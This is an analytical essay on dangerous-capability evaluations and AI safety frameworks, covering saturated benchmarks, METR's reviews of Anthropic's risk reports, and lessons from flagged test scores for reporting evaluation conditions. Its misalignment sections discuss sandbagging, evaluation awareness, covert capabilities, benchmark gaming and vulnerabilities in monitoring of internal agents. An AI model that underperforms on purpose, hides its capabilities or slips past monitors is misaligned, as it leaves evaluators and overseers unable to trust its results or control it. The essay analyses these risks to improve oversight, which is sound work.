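Several leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published *safety frameworks*, policies that name the capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Most are built around *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes itself as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. The report concluded that in the summer of 2025 the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low, though not negligible.

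Developers first used test scores mainly to rule danger out. A model that couldn't do tasks much easier than the dangerous one was presumably below the threshold. A model that passed might still be safe, but the developer needed harder tests or other arguments to show it.

Such tests are now running out. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the results fitted the existing trend. This judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a failed test would be. METR noted that a more confident judgement would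 need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

Anthropic has the same difficulty. Its best task-based tests of automated research have *saturated*, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. Saturation is also common elsewhere. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

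Without a test that models fail, the argument rests on judgement, and outside reviewers have sometimes disagreed with Anthropic's. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

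These two conclusions are compatible. A developer sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious harm, so that it has time to prepare. When a model crosses that threshold, the developer should start preparing, even if the current risk is low.

Critics and developers also disagree about what a developer must do after crossing a threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not show that risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when the tests are this uncertain, but it also means that a high score no longer automatically leads to any particular action. Outsiders therefore have more reason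 to want to see the developer's reasoning.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings from very low in February 2026 to low in August.

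Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for this rating in a series of claims, much as Kane's approach divides the interpretation of a score into separate inferences. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, such as the ability to act against their developers without getting caught. Later claims are that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely across a model's behaviour as a whole, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. Covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common.

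Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

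The earlier example illustrates the last criticism. Suppose a check raises an alarm for 20% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it raises no alarm, a starting probability of 30% falls only to 28%. Even after many such checks raised no alarm, the probability could still be close to 30%, especially if a model could evade all of them in the same way.

Limited capability is a stronger argument, because a model that can't carry out a harmful plan is safe whatever its aims. But the argument depends on low scores being trustworthy, and a misaligned model could do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Larger budgets and better prompts may not fix this. METR (2026) raised a related problem in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, warning that if a model can tell it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave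 elsewhere.

The argument from limited capability will also stop holding, because each new model is more capable than the last. Once the models can carry out the harmful plan, the case for low risk will have to rest on their aims and on the safeguards, the parts Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.

Safeguards need testing as much as models do. The Next Web reports that for eleven months Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on about 133 million conversations with contractors. A risk assessment that relied on those filters would have been wrong, however well the filters worked when they ran. METR says in a summary of its work that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

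Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

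### From flagged scores to full reports

American testing organisations used to warn readers about doubtful scores by flagging them as accommodated. Sireci (2004), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests*, quotes the rule in the 1999 edition of the *Standards*. An organisation should not flag a score if credible evidence showed that accommodated and ordinary scores were comparable. Without such evidence, it should give specific information about how the test was changed, where the law allowed. The *Standards* did not specify how much evidence was enough, and small samples made good evidence hard to get.

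Legal challenges did much to end the practice. In 1999 Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, sued the Educational Testing Service (ETS) for flagging his score on the GMAT, a business school admissions test that he had taken with extra time and a special computer device. ETS settled in 2001 and stopped flagging scores on the GMAT, the GRE and several other tests. A panel of experts then considered flags on the SAT. A majority advised against them, and the College Board, which owns the test, dropped them in 2003. The ACT followed. The LSAT's flags for extra time lasted until a settlement in 2014.

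A flag on a test score revealed the test taker's disability and cast doubt on a score that might have been sound. It didn't show how far the score was off, or in which direction.

Sireci suggested a more informative approach, treating the accommodated test as a second form of the exam and *equating* the two, which means working out which scores on one correspond to which scores on the other. An organisation could do this by giving the accommodated version to a random sample of nondisabled candidates. But extra time can help disabled and nondisabled candidates by different amounts, so a conversion based on one group could be wrong for the other.

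Most of the arguments against flagging scores don't apply to AI. A model has no medical history to keep private, and the evaluator chose the test conditions. Readers need to know those conditions because they can change a score by tens of percentage points. But a warning alone would leave readers to work out what the score means, so evaluators should also report what they did to find out. The table gives an invented example for a cybersecurity test.

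| Part of the report | What it should state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the score is supposed to support | The model can break into small company networks without expert help |
| Conditions | Model and test versions, tools, budget, attempts, refusals | Version 2.1 with a code runner, up to 50 million tokens, five attempts at each of 60 tasks, safety filters off, refusals on two tasks |
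| Result | Scores with margins of error, at more than one budget | 24 tasks solved with 10 million tokens and 36 with 50 million, and still rising |
| Route checks | Searches for shortcuts and barriers, with exploited attempts listed separately | Staff read the records of all 36 successes and found three that exploited the scorer |
| Outside evidence | Results from beyond the test, or a statement that there are none | The model got into two of six practice networks with active defenders |

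In the example, three of the 36 successes were exploits, so 33 count as earned. The score was still rising at the largest budget, so 33 is not an upper limit on what the model could do. Results from the practice networks suggest that active defenders make the task harder, but six networks are too few to estimate how much harder.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting a model's capabilities, the robustness of its behaviour and its developer's openness as separate kinds of evidence. In a single safety score, a developer's thorough documentation could offset the fact that its model is easy to misuse. They also recommend that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and record the exact model version they tested.

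A report should also say who supplied the evidence and who could change the text. METR (2026) opened its September 2026 summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 by explaining that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it already knew about earlier models. It ran only a few evaluations of its own, over ten working days. Readers can see from this that the assessment depends heavily on Anthropic's own figures.

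Publishing the full details of a dangerous-capability test may help attackers or rival developers. But Cotra, who took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while outsiders have to rely on judgements they can't examine. For example, companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

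METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows one way to handle secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know that it exists, that the conclusions depend on it, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation, even for those who had seen it.
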